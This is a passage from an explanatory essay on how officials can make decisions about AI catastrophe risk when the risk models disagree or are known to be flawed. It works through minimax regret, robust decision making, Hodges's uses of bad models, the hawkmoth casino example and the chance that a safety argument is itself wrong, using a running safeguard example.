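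Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, objected to the pessimism of looking only at worst cases and proposed minimizing the largest regret instead, a rule called minimax regret. In the table, this rule favors the safeguard, which is never more than 4 units worse than the best choice, while delay could waste 9.1 units if the 1% model is right. The indicative values from the three models enter the table as unweighted columns. Only the extreme columns matter here, so the official could delete the 8% model without changing any option's largest regret.

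An analyst can also use probabilities for some uncertainties and regret for others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy by averaging over the uncertain inputs within each climate-economy model, then applying minimax regret across rival model structures. An AI analyst could similarly put a probability distribution on hardware prices while keeping Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe and Soares's requirements for survival as separate risk models.

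A defect of minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can affect the choice between the others. Suppose the highest of the three models gives 40% instead of 30%. The safeguard's largest regret becomes 8 units, still less than delay's 9.1, so the official should buy the safeguard. Now suppose a new law forbids doing nothing, which the official was going to reject anyway. Under the 1% model the best remaining option is the safeguard, at 2.5 units, so delay's largest regret falls to 7.6. That is less than the safeguard's 8, so the official should now delay. Neither expected value nor the worst-case rule has this problem.

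### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, measures how wrong an estimate can be before an option stops being good enough. The official supplies a best estimate and a requirement, such as an expected cost of no more than 15 units. For each option, the analyst widens a range around the estimate until the worst case inside it breaks the requirement. The best option is the one that tolerates the widest range.

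If the estimated risk is 8% and the limit is 15 units, doing nothing is acceptable up to a risk of 15%, the safeguard up to 26% and delay up to 50%, so the official should delay. If the limit is 10 units, doing nothing is acceptable up to 10% and the safeguard up to 16%, but delay comes to 10.8 units even at the 8% estimate, which is over the limit, so the official should buy the safeguard. Delay and the safeguard tie when the limit is 12 units.

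The choice in this case therefore depends almost entirely on the requirement. The estimate, which uses the indicative value, hardly matters, because lowering it from 8% to 7% would add one percentage point to the margin of every option that meets the limit. The estimate would matter more if several inputs were uncertain, because the analyst would have to decide how fast to widen the range for each one.

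Info-gap analysis suits an official who must stay within a real limit, such as a fixed budget. It suits catastrophic risk less well, because it identifies the point where an option first fails but doesn't measure how badly the option does beyond that point. The safeguard exceeds the 15-unit limit at any risk above 26%, but it costs 17 units at 30% risk and 32 units at 60%.

### Sets of probabilities and confidence

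Some theorists think a person with little evidence shouldn't have a single probability. Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, illustrate this with two coins. A probability of one half is supported by evidence for a coin that has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, but it is a guess for a coin nobody has ever tossed. Many people would rather bet on the first coin, which seems reasonable, but an expected-value maximizer who assigns one half to both has no reason to prefer either.

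The alternative is to represent the evidence with a set of probabilities, which can be narrow for the first coin and wide for the second. Each option then has an expected value under each probability in the set. If one option has the highest expected value under every probability, the official can choose it. Otherwise the official needs a further rule, such as choosing the option whose minimum expected value is highest. This extends the worst-case rule from the table to a range of probabilities.

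A less extreme rule takes a weighted average of each option's highest and lowest expected cost, and picks the option with the lowest average. With probabilities ranging from 1% to 30%, that option is taking no action if the highest cost gets less than about 10% of the weight, the safeguard if it gets between 10% and about 66%, and delay if it gets more. A more cautious official gives the highest cost more weight, so two officials with the same set of probabilities can still make different choices.

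One could also weight each possible probability by one's confidence in it. But averaging expected values with those weights gives the same choices as ordinary expected value, so it can't represent a preference for the well-tested coin. Most of the rules that can represent it need exact numerical weights. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, who discuss these rules, doubt that someone who struggles to give a precise probability would find it easier to give a precise weight for each possible probability.

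Hill's own rule requires only that the decision maker rank sets of probabilities by their confidence in them. They start with a narrow set containing their best estimates and surround it with wider sets, which they hold with more confidence. The higher the stakes, the wider the set they use. A person deciding whether to ride a bus without a ticket can rely on the narrow set, while a government deciding whether to build a nuclear plant near a town needs a wide one.

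The rule suits the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which ranks its confidence in them from very low to very high without giving it a number. In its fifth assessment, the panel said with medium confidence that a doubling of carbon dioxide was very unlikely (a probability of 0–10%) to warm the world by more than 6°C. In an illustration by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, a policymaker who needs high confidence has to widen that range to 0–20%.

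Suppose an official's narrow set for the AI system runs from 4% to 12%, and a wider set, which the official trusts more, runs from 1% to 30%. For a small decision the official uses the narrow set. The highest costs are 12 units with no action, 8 with the safeguard and 11.2 with delay, so under the worst-case rule the official chooses the safeguard. If every cost and loss were a thousand times larger, the official might use the wide set and delay. That change in scale would not alter the choice of an expected-value maximizer, or of someone who applied the worst-case rule to a fixed set.

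I find this the most natural of the rules for AI, where people often say they have a best guess but wouldn't bet the world on it. But the rule is demanding to apply. An official needs the nested sets, a measure of the stakes, and a coefficient of caution that turns the stakes into a required level of confidence. The IPCC's findings don't determine the sets uniquely, because the panel gives confidence levels for only some probability ranges, so someone has to fill in the gaps.

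### Adding a fourth model

Critics object that all these methods still rely on probabilities, because the official implicitly uses them when deciding which models to include. Adding a fourth model to the table, with the risk at 60%, tests this objection. The expected costs under that model are 60 units with no action, 32 with the safeguard and 16 with delay. The safeguard's largest regret rises from 4 to 16 while delay's stays at 9.1, so minimax regret now favors delay. Adding any model with a risk above about 43% would have the same effect.

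An expected-value maximizer would react more gradually. Equal weights on the original three models give an average risk of 13%. The 60% model would need a weight of about 15% to raise the average to 20%, where delay starts to have a lower expected loss than the safeguard. Under minimax regret, the 60% model has its full effect as soon as the official includes it, however little anyone believes it, and adding ten more models at 8% would not offset it.

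Published estimates show the same problem. If the loss is the catastrophe in Carlsmith's report, his range, which reaches about 40%, favors the safeguard. Adding Soares's estimate of above 77% switches the choice to delay. An official who leaves out Soares's estimate needs a reason, and the obvious one, that the estimate is too improbable to consider, is a judgment about probability.

The philosopher John Broome would say that the official should have made such judgments openly from the start. He tells climate policymakers to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". Bradley, Helgeson and Hill quote this advice and reply that policymakers can reasonably refuse to base a decision on guesses made only to complete a formula, especially when the stakes are high.

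Dominitz and Manski accept the premise of the objection. They write that the chosen action "can vary markedly" with the states one admits. They say the list of states should avoid both "incredible certitude", a strong belief without a credible foundation, and the nihilism of ignoring credible information. They admit that this only moves the vagueness into the word "credible". But they also recommend starting with minimal assumptions, strengthening them step by step and seeing what each one adds to the conclusion.

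The procedure works well here. If the official allows the risk to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, delay's largest regret is 10 units and the safeguard's is 32. The procedure favors the safeguard only if the official can defend the claim that the risk is below 45%. That is still a judgment about probability, but it is much easier than choosing a full set of weights.

The objection therefore applies to anyone who presents minimax regret as a way to avoid judging how likely the models are. It also applies to Hill's rule, since someone has to decide how wide a set must be before it includes the 60% model. The objection is weaker when the official publishes the 45% bound along with the choice, because people who disagree then know what to dispute.

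### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method developed at the research institute RAND, looks for bounds of this kind. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe running models hundreds or thousands of times to see how plans perform in many plausible futures, instead of using them to describe one best-estimate future. This use of a model is called exploratory modeling. The analysis goes in a loop:

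1. Officials and other interested parties propose a plan, list the uncertain factors and agree on what would count as failure.
2. Analysts simulate the plan under many combinations of those factors.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the failures from the successes.
4. The parties revise the plan to deal with those conditions, and the analysts test it again.

For a small version using the AI example, suppose the risk is 1%, 8%, 15%, 30% or 60%, the safeguard removes 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of it, and a regret of more than 5 units counts as a failure. Buying the safeguard then fails in 5 of the 25 cases. In all five, the risk is at least 30% and the safeguard removes half of it or less. Only one other case meets both conditions, so they describe well when buying the safeguard fails.

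The official could buy the safeguard, test it, and switch to delay if it removes half of the risk or less. Leaving aside any harm during the test, this plan also fails in 5 cases, but these are now cases where the safeguard is weak and the risk is only 1% or 8%, so the delay wastes money. The largest regret drops from 40 units to 11.1. If the official also had a reliable sign that the risk was 30% or more, and delayed only when the risk was that high and the safeguard was weak, the plan would never fail. The analysis therefore shows what the official most needs to detect, although nobody yet has such a sign for AI catastrophe.

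The analysis takes indicative values as ranges, and the official can put off judging their probability until it has narrowed the question to a few conditions. If five of 25 cases fail, that doesn't mean the chance of failure is 20%, because the count depends on how the analyst spaced the cases. Adding five more risks below 8% would halve the share of cases that fail without changing the actual chance of failure.

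Some of the best-documented studies come from water planning. In 2010 Robert Lempert and David Groves published one on the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in southern California. They tested the agency's long-term plan in several hundred simulated futures, and the plan's costs exceeded an agreed ceiling in roughly a quarter of them. Most of those failures occurred when three things happened together: rainfall fell sharply, climate change cut the water the agency could import, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. The planners could see what the plan depended on without agreeing on the probability of a drier climate. They could then consider spending early on efficiency and monitoring supplies to trigger further investment if they ran short.

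Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, uses the method to find a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), he argues that advice in the form of predictions can undermine trust when experts and decision makers are both sure to be surprised. That is a good argument for testing plans widely, but if the simulation leaves out a route to failure, running it ten thousand times won't reveal it. The climate economics review *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* says that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique answer.

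### Completed analyses of AI policy

No complete robust decision making study of an AI policy appears to exist, but economists have completed several calculations that use regret or worst cases.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to the table above. In its model, a regulator decides how an AI company should divide its computing power during a period that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Without regulation, the company gives 50% to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the last two figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as judgments that define a scenario, not as estimates.

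The regulator doesn't know how safety research works. Gan lists 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, whether it also speeds up capabilities, and whether the danger continues after the period ends. The regulator must choose one fixed split for all of them. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late.

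If customers can use all the computing power that becomes available at the end of the period, the minimax-regret split is 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers. Its largest regret is 5.90 percentage points of catastrophe probability. Almost all the regret comes from the three cases in which safety research also speeds up capabilities. In the other ten cases, regret is zero to two decimal places, so a regulator who excluded those three would have no reason to choose a different split. Adding cases therefore doesn't always change the choice, although adding the 60% model did.

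The calculation also gives a rough guide to research priorities. Knowing in advance whether safety research speeds up capabilities would cut the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.90. Gan warns that the comparison assumes free and perfect information, so it doesn't estimate the value of any real study.

An option can have low regret and still be very risky. In one of the cases where danger continues after the period, the chosen split leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, yet its regret is zero because no other split on Gan's list that meets the limits does better. Stopping development is not among the options, so a regulator can't use the regret table to decide whether the company should go ahead at all.

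The list of 13 also leaves out an important uncertainty, which is whether customers can use the extra computing power at the end of the period. If they can't, the best fixed split cuts capability research to 41%. Its largest regret is 4.86 points, compared with 8.92 for the best split that leaves capability research unchanged. Gan calculates the two situations separately instead of treating them as states in one table, so the regulator still has to decide which to plan for.

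*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies worst-case reasoning to a similar scenario, in which the regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe under a ceiling close to 1% and to limit any delay to 12 months. The regulator can guarantee both promises only if they hold at every level of safety-research productivity it can't rule out. Without protection, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Even with all computing power devoted to it, that takes at least 17.2 months at the productivity Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments. Development can last at most 30 months, so no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value.

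The regulator therefore needs a lower bound on the productivity of safety research rather than an estimate. One policy Gan examines does all the safety research first and then repeats the normal course of development. This policy requires a bound at most 21% above the minimum that any policy requires. At that bound, a version that also puts spare computing power into safety research leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years. But nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so the regulator has little basis for ruling out productivity below the bound.

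Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo have proved more general results. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) studies a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn about a technology's dangers. It shows that rules chosen without regard to the worst case can perform extremely badly if the developer learns in the least convenient way. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) finds that a limit on the pace of development, adjusted as evidence arrives, is robust to the developer's preferences and to how it learns. These theorems are about a type of rule and don't specify how fast AI companies should go.

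### Exercises and proposals

RAND has also run many AI crisis exercises that use human players instead of simulated futures. Rich Girven describes 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play, and says the goal is preparedness, not prediction. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, a robot insurgency, in which players took the roles of senior US security officials and recommended a response. Such exercises can reveal options and obstacles that a modeler would miss, but four runs are too few to map the conditions under which a policy fails.

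Other work proposes using these ideas but does not carry out the calculation. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance, valuable because it can reveal unintended consequences before a rule takes effect. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a robust option, arguing that the United States should prioritize measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and that keep the country's long-term options open. To test this strategy, analysts would have to simulate it alongside alternatives, such as racing ahead or slowing development, and find the conditions under which each fails.

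## What a model known to be wrong can and cannot support

A regret table or a break-even calculation works with whatever numbers the official enters, and neither shows whether a risk model is good enough to supply them. Military analysts faced this problem decades ago because they had to advise on weapons and supplies for wars that had not happened. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) worked out what they could legitimately do with their models.

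James Hodges, then at RAND, calls a model "bad" if some data contradict it, if part of it is grossly implausible, or if it is conjectural because the data that could test it are ambiguous or don't exist. By this definition, every model of AI catastrophe is bad. Hodges meant the word to be polemical, but he thinks bad models are often useful, and he lists six legitimate uses.

| Use | Example | How to evaluate it |
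|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | An Air Force program for scheduling repairs also displays where working and broken parts are | Check that it reads the right data and summarizes them correctly |
| Running part of an automatic system | A traffic model controls the signals on freeway ramps | Measure how well the whole system works |
| A fortiori argument | A model that makes part failures too predictable still favors a flexible supply system | Check the three parts of the argument |
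| Aid to thinking | A combat simulation prompts an analyst to investigate something new | Compare the number of good ideas with the cost, and confirm the ideas elsewhere |
| Selling an idea | An architect shows a scale model to investors | Check that it represents the idea and shows the benefits, and warn people about its limits |
| Training | A train simulator shows zebra stripes instead of passing telegraph poles, which can flicker and distract trainees | Check whether trainees learn the intended behavior |

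Most of these uses don't require anyone to believe the model. An engineer can use an unrealistic traffic model to control highway ramps as long as the traffic moves. But the engineer has to measure real traffic, because all the control system's assumptions are true inside the model, which makes a test there the easiest possible one. An AI company has the same problem if it tests a monitoring tool only in a simulation that shares the tool's assumptions.

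The a fortiori argument is the only one of the six that uses a bad model's output as evidence about which policy is better.

### Arguing from an error in a known direction

An a fortiori ("with even greater force") argument works when a model errs in a known direction and correcting the error would strengthen the conclusion.

Hodges's main example is Air Force spare parts. One kind of supply system predicts which parts will fail and stocks them in advance, while another responds quickly to whatever fails. The standard models treat failures as more predictable than decades of data show them to be, which favors the predictive system. If the responsive system does better even in these models, it should do better still in reality.

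The argument has three parts, and each needs its own check:

1. *If the model were accurate, the option would be best.* The analyst only has to do the calculation correctly.
2. *The model marks a boundary on the real situation.* This is a claim about the world, so it needs evidence. For spare parts, the evidence is the record of past failures.
3. *The ways in which reality departs from the model favor the option.* When failures are less predictable, a responsive system can adapt and an unresponsive one can't.

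Hodges accepts changing the model's inputs and rerunning it as a check on the third part only if the input values are the only thing wrong with the model. Otherwise the test relies on the structure that is in doubt. In the spare-parts case he appeals to common sense about supply systems, which he calls "acceptable, although not squeaky clean". Checking the third part also gets harder as a model grows, because interactions between its parts hide the direction of its errors, so a small model is usually better for this purpose.

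In JANUS, a combat simulation, new weapons work as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident. The army can therefore reject a weapon that does badly in JANUS, since it would probably do worse in battle, but a good result is no reason to buy a weapon, since it might still fail in battle.

A company could use the cyberattack example from the first section to make an a fortiori argument. In that example, an AI system gives an amateur a 50% chance of success at each of four steps, or about 6% overall if the steps are independent. Suppose a successful attack costs 100 units, and the company can add a filter that costs 2 units and halves the chance of success.

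The first part holds. With independent steps, the filter saves about 3.1 units, which is more than it costs.

The second part requires two things. The steps must not be negatively correlated, which is plausible because the skills an attack needs tend to go together. The 50% figure must also not be too high, as it could be if it comes from a laboratory test in which nobody defends the target. If the real figure is 40% and the steps are independent, the amateur succeeds only 2.6% of the time, and the filter isn't worth buying. The model would then have one error that understates the risk and another that overstates it, so it would no longer give a lower bound on the risk. The modeler can fix this by using a deliberately low figure. The filter pays for itself as long as each step has at least a 45% chance of success.

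The third part depends on how the filter works. If the steps are correlated, the attack is more likely to succeed, which strengthens the case for the filter unless correlation also makes the filter less effective. It might, because whatever gets an amateur through all four steps might also help them disguise their requests. But if the steps are perfectly correlated, the attack succeeds 50% of the time, and the filter has to remove only 4% of the risk to justify its cost, compared with 32% if the steps are independent. The filter could therefore lose most of its effectiveness and still be worth buying.

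So the argument supports the filter, provided the company can defend 45% as a minimum for each step. The same model could not support leaving the filter out, because it gives only a lower bound on the risk of misuse, and the true risk could be higher. To argue against the filter, the company would need a model that overstates the risk, perhaps by assuming that anyone who completes the hardest step also completes the others.

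### Suggesting without establishing

Hodges argues that a bad model can give insight only into its own assumptions, though people often credit such models with "insight" more broadly. A bad model, he writes, "can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth". A surprising result may lead the user to learn something about the world, but the evidence has to come from the world itself.

He illustrates this with a joke about his 15-year-old nephew. A research team prepares several sets of briefing charts with blanks where a combat model's results would go, and pays the nephew to fill in the numbers. The team then tries to explain each set and throws away any it can't. The remaining charts suggest ideas for much less money than the model would, and the team has as much reason to believe those ideas as it would if the numbers had come from the model.

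Hodges says that modelers usually check a combat model by asking whether its results look reasonable, and change the model if they don't. The results that survive are those the modelers could explain, as with the nephew's charts. This is his answer to the objection that the nephew's numbers don't follow from anything, whereas a model's results follow from assumptions with some substance.

AI modelers can easily do the same thing. Carlsmith may have done so when he checked his six-step estimate against a three-step version, because he already knew what answer to expect. Unlike the nephew's numbers, though, a model like Carlsmith's lets a critic who rejects the total find the step they disagree with and work out how much it matters. That makes the model useful for deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't make its 5% estimate any more likely to be correct.

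Hodges also describes a RAND manager who argued that some decisions need a specific number, such as the ratio of US to Soviet cuts in an arms treaty. The manager saw no harm in using a model to produce the number if people would accept it only from a model. Hodges objects that this hides the real basis for the number. The same objection would apply to a regulator who chose a risk threshold by judgment and then found a model that produced it.

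### Good enough for the decision

The philosopher Wendy Parker developed the idea of adequacy for purpose in her work on climate models. Every climate model is false in some respects, so she argues that scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose instead of trying to confirm the model as a whole. Evidence that a model reproduces past global temperatures may support using it to project future ones, but may do little to support using it to project rainfall in one valley.

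Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, apply this standard to forecasts for aid agencies. The START Network, a group of humanitarian organizations, takes up to 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to spend it. For a heatwave in Pakistan, weather models can give a reasonably confident forecast several days ahead, which is early enough. For other hazards, the forecast may contain almost no useful information. The network should then decide on other grounds, even if that forecast is the best available.

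The decision analyst Lawrence Phillips used a related idea to decide when to stop building a model. He called a model "requisite" if its form and content are just sufficient to settle the problem. The people who must make the decision help build it, and they stop when further work gives them no new insights. For an official considering the 2-unit safeguard from the earlier sections, a requisite model might contain only the risk, the share of it that the safeguard removes, the loss and the cost. A detailed forecast of computer prices would be worth adding only if it could move the estimated risk across the 4% break-even point.

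This is a good way to avoid wasted effort, but a group can run out of new insights because everyone in it has overlooked the same thing. A model can therefore be requisite for the group and still not be adequate for the purpose.

### Mistaking the model for the world

Thompson and Smith use "model-land" to mean an imaginary world in which simulations are perfect. People are in model-land when they treat the share of simulation runs with some result as the real probability of that result. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues give an example in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*. A forecaster runs a weather model five times to see whether it will rain at a given place and time ten days ahead. None of the runs shows rain, so the forecaster reports a 0% chance, and the organizer of an outdoor event makes no plans for rain.

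A model gives zero probability to any event it can't produce. Thompson and Smith call such an event a "Big Surprise" if it turns out to matter, and say these surprises are much too frequent in meteorology, geology and economics. Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily help, and can make it less accurate.

They describe two ways to judge how far to trust a model. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened and learn how reliable each kind is. Climate scientists can't do this for the year 2100, so they have to use expert judgment about how the model differs from the world. The IPCC used such judgment in its fifth assessment. Climate models gave a 90% range for global temperature in 2100, but the panel judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. Katzav and colleagues point out that researchers who study the effects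 of climate change typically use only the models' range, which leaves out the panel's correction.

A correction of that size can change a decision. Suppose a risk model gives a 90% range of 1% to 3% for the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the risk averages 2% if it is within the range, 20% if it is above and 0.5% if it is below. Someone who accepts the range as stated allows a 5% chance of a higher risk and gets an overall probability of about 2.8%, which is too low to justify the safeguard. Someone who gives the range only a two-thirds chance of being right, with errors equally likely in both directions, gets about 4.8% and should buy it. In this example, the judgment about how far to trust the model matters more than anything the model calculates. Models of AI catastrophe are even harder to test than climate models, which researchers can at least check against past temperatures.

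Running many models doesn't solve this problem. *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, by Stainforth, Allen and colleagues, discusses an ensemble of 408 versions of one climate model with different settings for poorly understood processes. When carbon dioxide was doubled, winter rainfall around the Mediterranean fell by 28% in one version and rose by 20% in another. More versions could widen this range but not narrow it, so the spread of an ensemble is a minimum width for the uncertainty.

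The results may also cluster in the middle of the range without the middle being more likely, because the pattern depends on which versions the modelers tried. For example, one setting is the speed at which ice falls through clouds. The modelers could have used its inverse, the time the ice stays in the cloud, without changing any single simulation. But evenly spaced speeds give a completely different distribution of results from evenly spaced times. Agreement between separate research groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups learn from the same textbooks, read one another's papers and face the same limits on computing power.

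The same is true of economic models of AI risk. Jones's 10 million simulations all used the same equations, and none used a value of life as low as Chevalier's.

A wide ensemble is therefore more informative than a narrow one. If the estimates from an official's risk models fall on both sides of the break-even probability, adding similar models won't resolve the disagreement, and the official should look for a robust option. If the estimates all fall on one side, as 6% and 30% did, the official still needs a reason to think no credible model would give an estimate on the other.

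### The casino that used a nearly correct model

In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) built a simulation to show that a nearly correct model may not give nearly correct probabilities.

They imagine an apprentice who forecasts the number of fish in a pond. Let r be the density of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. The apprentice calculates each week's density from the previous week's with the equation

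next r = 4r(1 − r)

The fish actually follow a slightly different equation:

next r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × 3.2 × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

If the two equations start from the same density, their results never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. But each week's result is the starting point for the next, so the difference can grow. If the pond starts at 20% of its capacity, the apprentice's equation gives 82% after four weeks and the true equation gives 79%. After eight weeks, the apprentice's equation gives 40% and the true equation gives 93%.

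The system is also chaotic, so a tiny error in measuring the first week's density can have large effects later. Forecasters usually handle this by running a model from many slightly different starting points and counting the results. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting points through both equations and sorted the results into 32 ranges of density. The two forecasts overlapped fairly well after four weeks and hardly at all after eight. The team repeated this for 2,048 initial distributions. After eight weeks, the apprentice's forecast roughly matched the correct one in only about a quarter of cases, and in nearly half, the two forecasts were about as far apart as in the first example.

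The apprentice then opens a casino, using only the four-week forecasts, which still look good. Customers bet on which of the 32 ranges the density will fall in after four weeks. The apprentice sets the odds from the model's probabilities, so a winning £1 bet on a range with a probability of one-tenth pays £10. Nine gamblers arrive with £1,000 each. In every round, each bets a tenth of their money on the ranges whose stated probability is within a certain band, such as one-eighth to one-quarter. They know nothing about the pond that the apprentice doesn't know.

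After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine gamblers had at least ten times their original money, and the other two had gone broke. To check that the casino hadn't just been unlucky, Frigg and colleagues gave it £1 million and ran it with each of the 2,048 initial distributions. It went bankrupt in every run, mostly within a few rounds and after 40 at the latest.

The casino's biggest losses come from events that the model wrongly treats as unlikely. If the model assigns a 1% chance to a range, the casino pays £100 for a winning £1 bet. If the true chance is 5%, the casino pays out £5 on average for every £1 it takes. The mistakes in the casino's favor don't make up for this, because a gambler can lose only the £1,000 they brought, while the winners keep betting their winnings.

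Frigg and colleagues found that the apprentice could stay in business by setting odds as if every event had at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 5%, two gamblers still made money. With 10%, one did, and with 20%, none did. But the adjusted numbers no longer add up to one, so they aren't probabilities, and an official can't put them into an ordinary expected-value calculation. The team leaves open how to make decisions with them.

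### How far the casino result generalizes

Frigg and colleagues conclude that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model (one whose output isn't simply proportional to its inputs) compromises its ability to give probabilities good enough to act on. This disputed claim is called the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a small error in the starting conditions has large consequences. Frigg and colleagues want modelers who make probability forecasts, such as the UK's detailed climate projections, with nonlinear models to show that their models don't have this problem.

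Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, object that this is an argument by analogy, and that differences between the pond and real climate models limit its force. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, challenge the mathematics. The two fish equations count as close only because their results are similar after one week. The paper proves that, by this standard, a modeler can add a small amount of any function and still have a "close" model. Some of these models will quickly diverge from the original, and others will stay near it forever. The pond example shows that models of the first kind exist, but gives no reason to think that ordinary modeling errors produce such models.

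Their other main objection concerns the theorems that Frigg and colleagues use to generalize from the pond. These theorems are about structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behavior the same. A single exception is enough to make a system unstable, and the exception needn't produce large errors. The solar system may well be structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict it extremely well.

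Nabergall and colleagues accept that small structural differences sometimes matter a great deal. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, one leading weather model predicted its landfall there very accurately, while another predicted that the storm would head out to sea. They conclude that modelers have to look at the evidence case by case. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that the criticisms fail. But the 2014 paper says that its general claim rests on plausibility arguments and that no rigorous proof exists. The casino example is therefore good evidence that a nearly correct model can be disastrous, but we can't infer much from it about how often this happens.

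Carlsmith's model is much less exposed to this problem than the pond, because it multiplies six numbers once and never feeds the result back in. If all six values are 10% too high, the product is 77% too high, a large but limited error. A risk model in which AI speeds up AI research does have a feedback loop, so before using its probabilities, an analyst should change the equations slightly, in several plausible ways, and see how much the results change.

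The official also needs less from the model than the casino does. The casino offers bets on every range, so it needs all 32 probabilities to be about right, while the official only needs to know whether one probability is above 4%.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

The casino lost most by trusting very low probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such numbers deserve special suspicion. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they calculate what it would be if their argument were sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is

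P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report gives only P(X | A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the reader's estimate of the risk. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

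*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 study of court cases over dangerous experiments, contains an extreme example.

The study reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at a conference in Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a number that small, nearly all the risk comes from the second term.

Flawed arguments are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. They also examine a safety argument that put the risk from an earlier collider at Brookhaven below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one flaw.

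The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the experiment is dangerous.

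The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), which nobody knows how to estimate well. If the reader in the first example had put it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would have been two in a billion. The formula therefore can't show that a collider is dangerous, but it shows which number the collider's defenders have to justify. They can also reduce P(not A) by adding independent arguments. A later report on the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would decay, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that if stable and neutral ones could destroy the Earth quickly, they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for the collider to be dangerous.

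For moderate probabilities, allowing for a flawed argument can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the argument behind Carlsmith's 5% is flawed. If a flaw would mean there was no risk, the total is 4%, and if it would mean catastrophe was certain, the total is 24%. Even at 4%, the official considering the safeguard would break even. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities people claim for AI risk are far from tiny, so the worry that someone could justify almost any precaution by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster has little relevance to AI.

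The formula is a much bigger problem for a company that wants to show that its AI system is safe. If its safety argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 10% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is at least one in 1,000, no matter how low the company's own estimate is.

Ord and colleagues warn that cautious assumptions don't remove this problem, and the warning also applies to a fortiori arguments. The argument for the filter could contain an unnoticed mistake. If there is a 10% chance of a mistake that would make the filter useless, its expected saving falls from 3.1 units to 2.8, which is still more than the 2 units it costs. The company should leave the filter out only if the chance of such a mistake is above 36%.

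## What happened when other fields used disputed models

Regulators and planners have made decisions with risk models that critics thought were badly wrong. The closest parallel to AI comes from nuclear power in the early 1970s, when American officials wanted to know the probability of a meltdown in a type of reactor that had never had one.

### Reactor accidents

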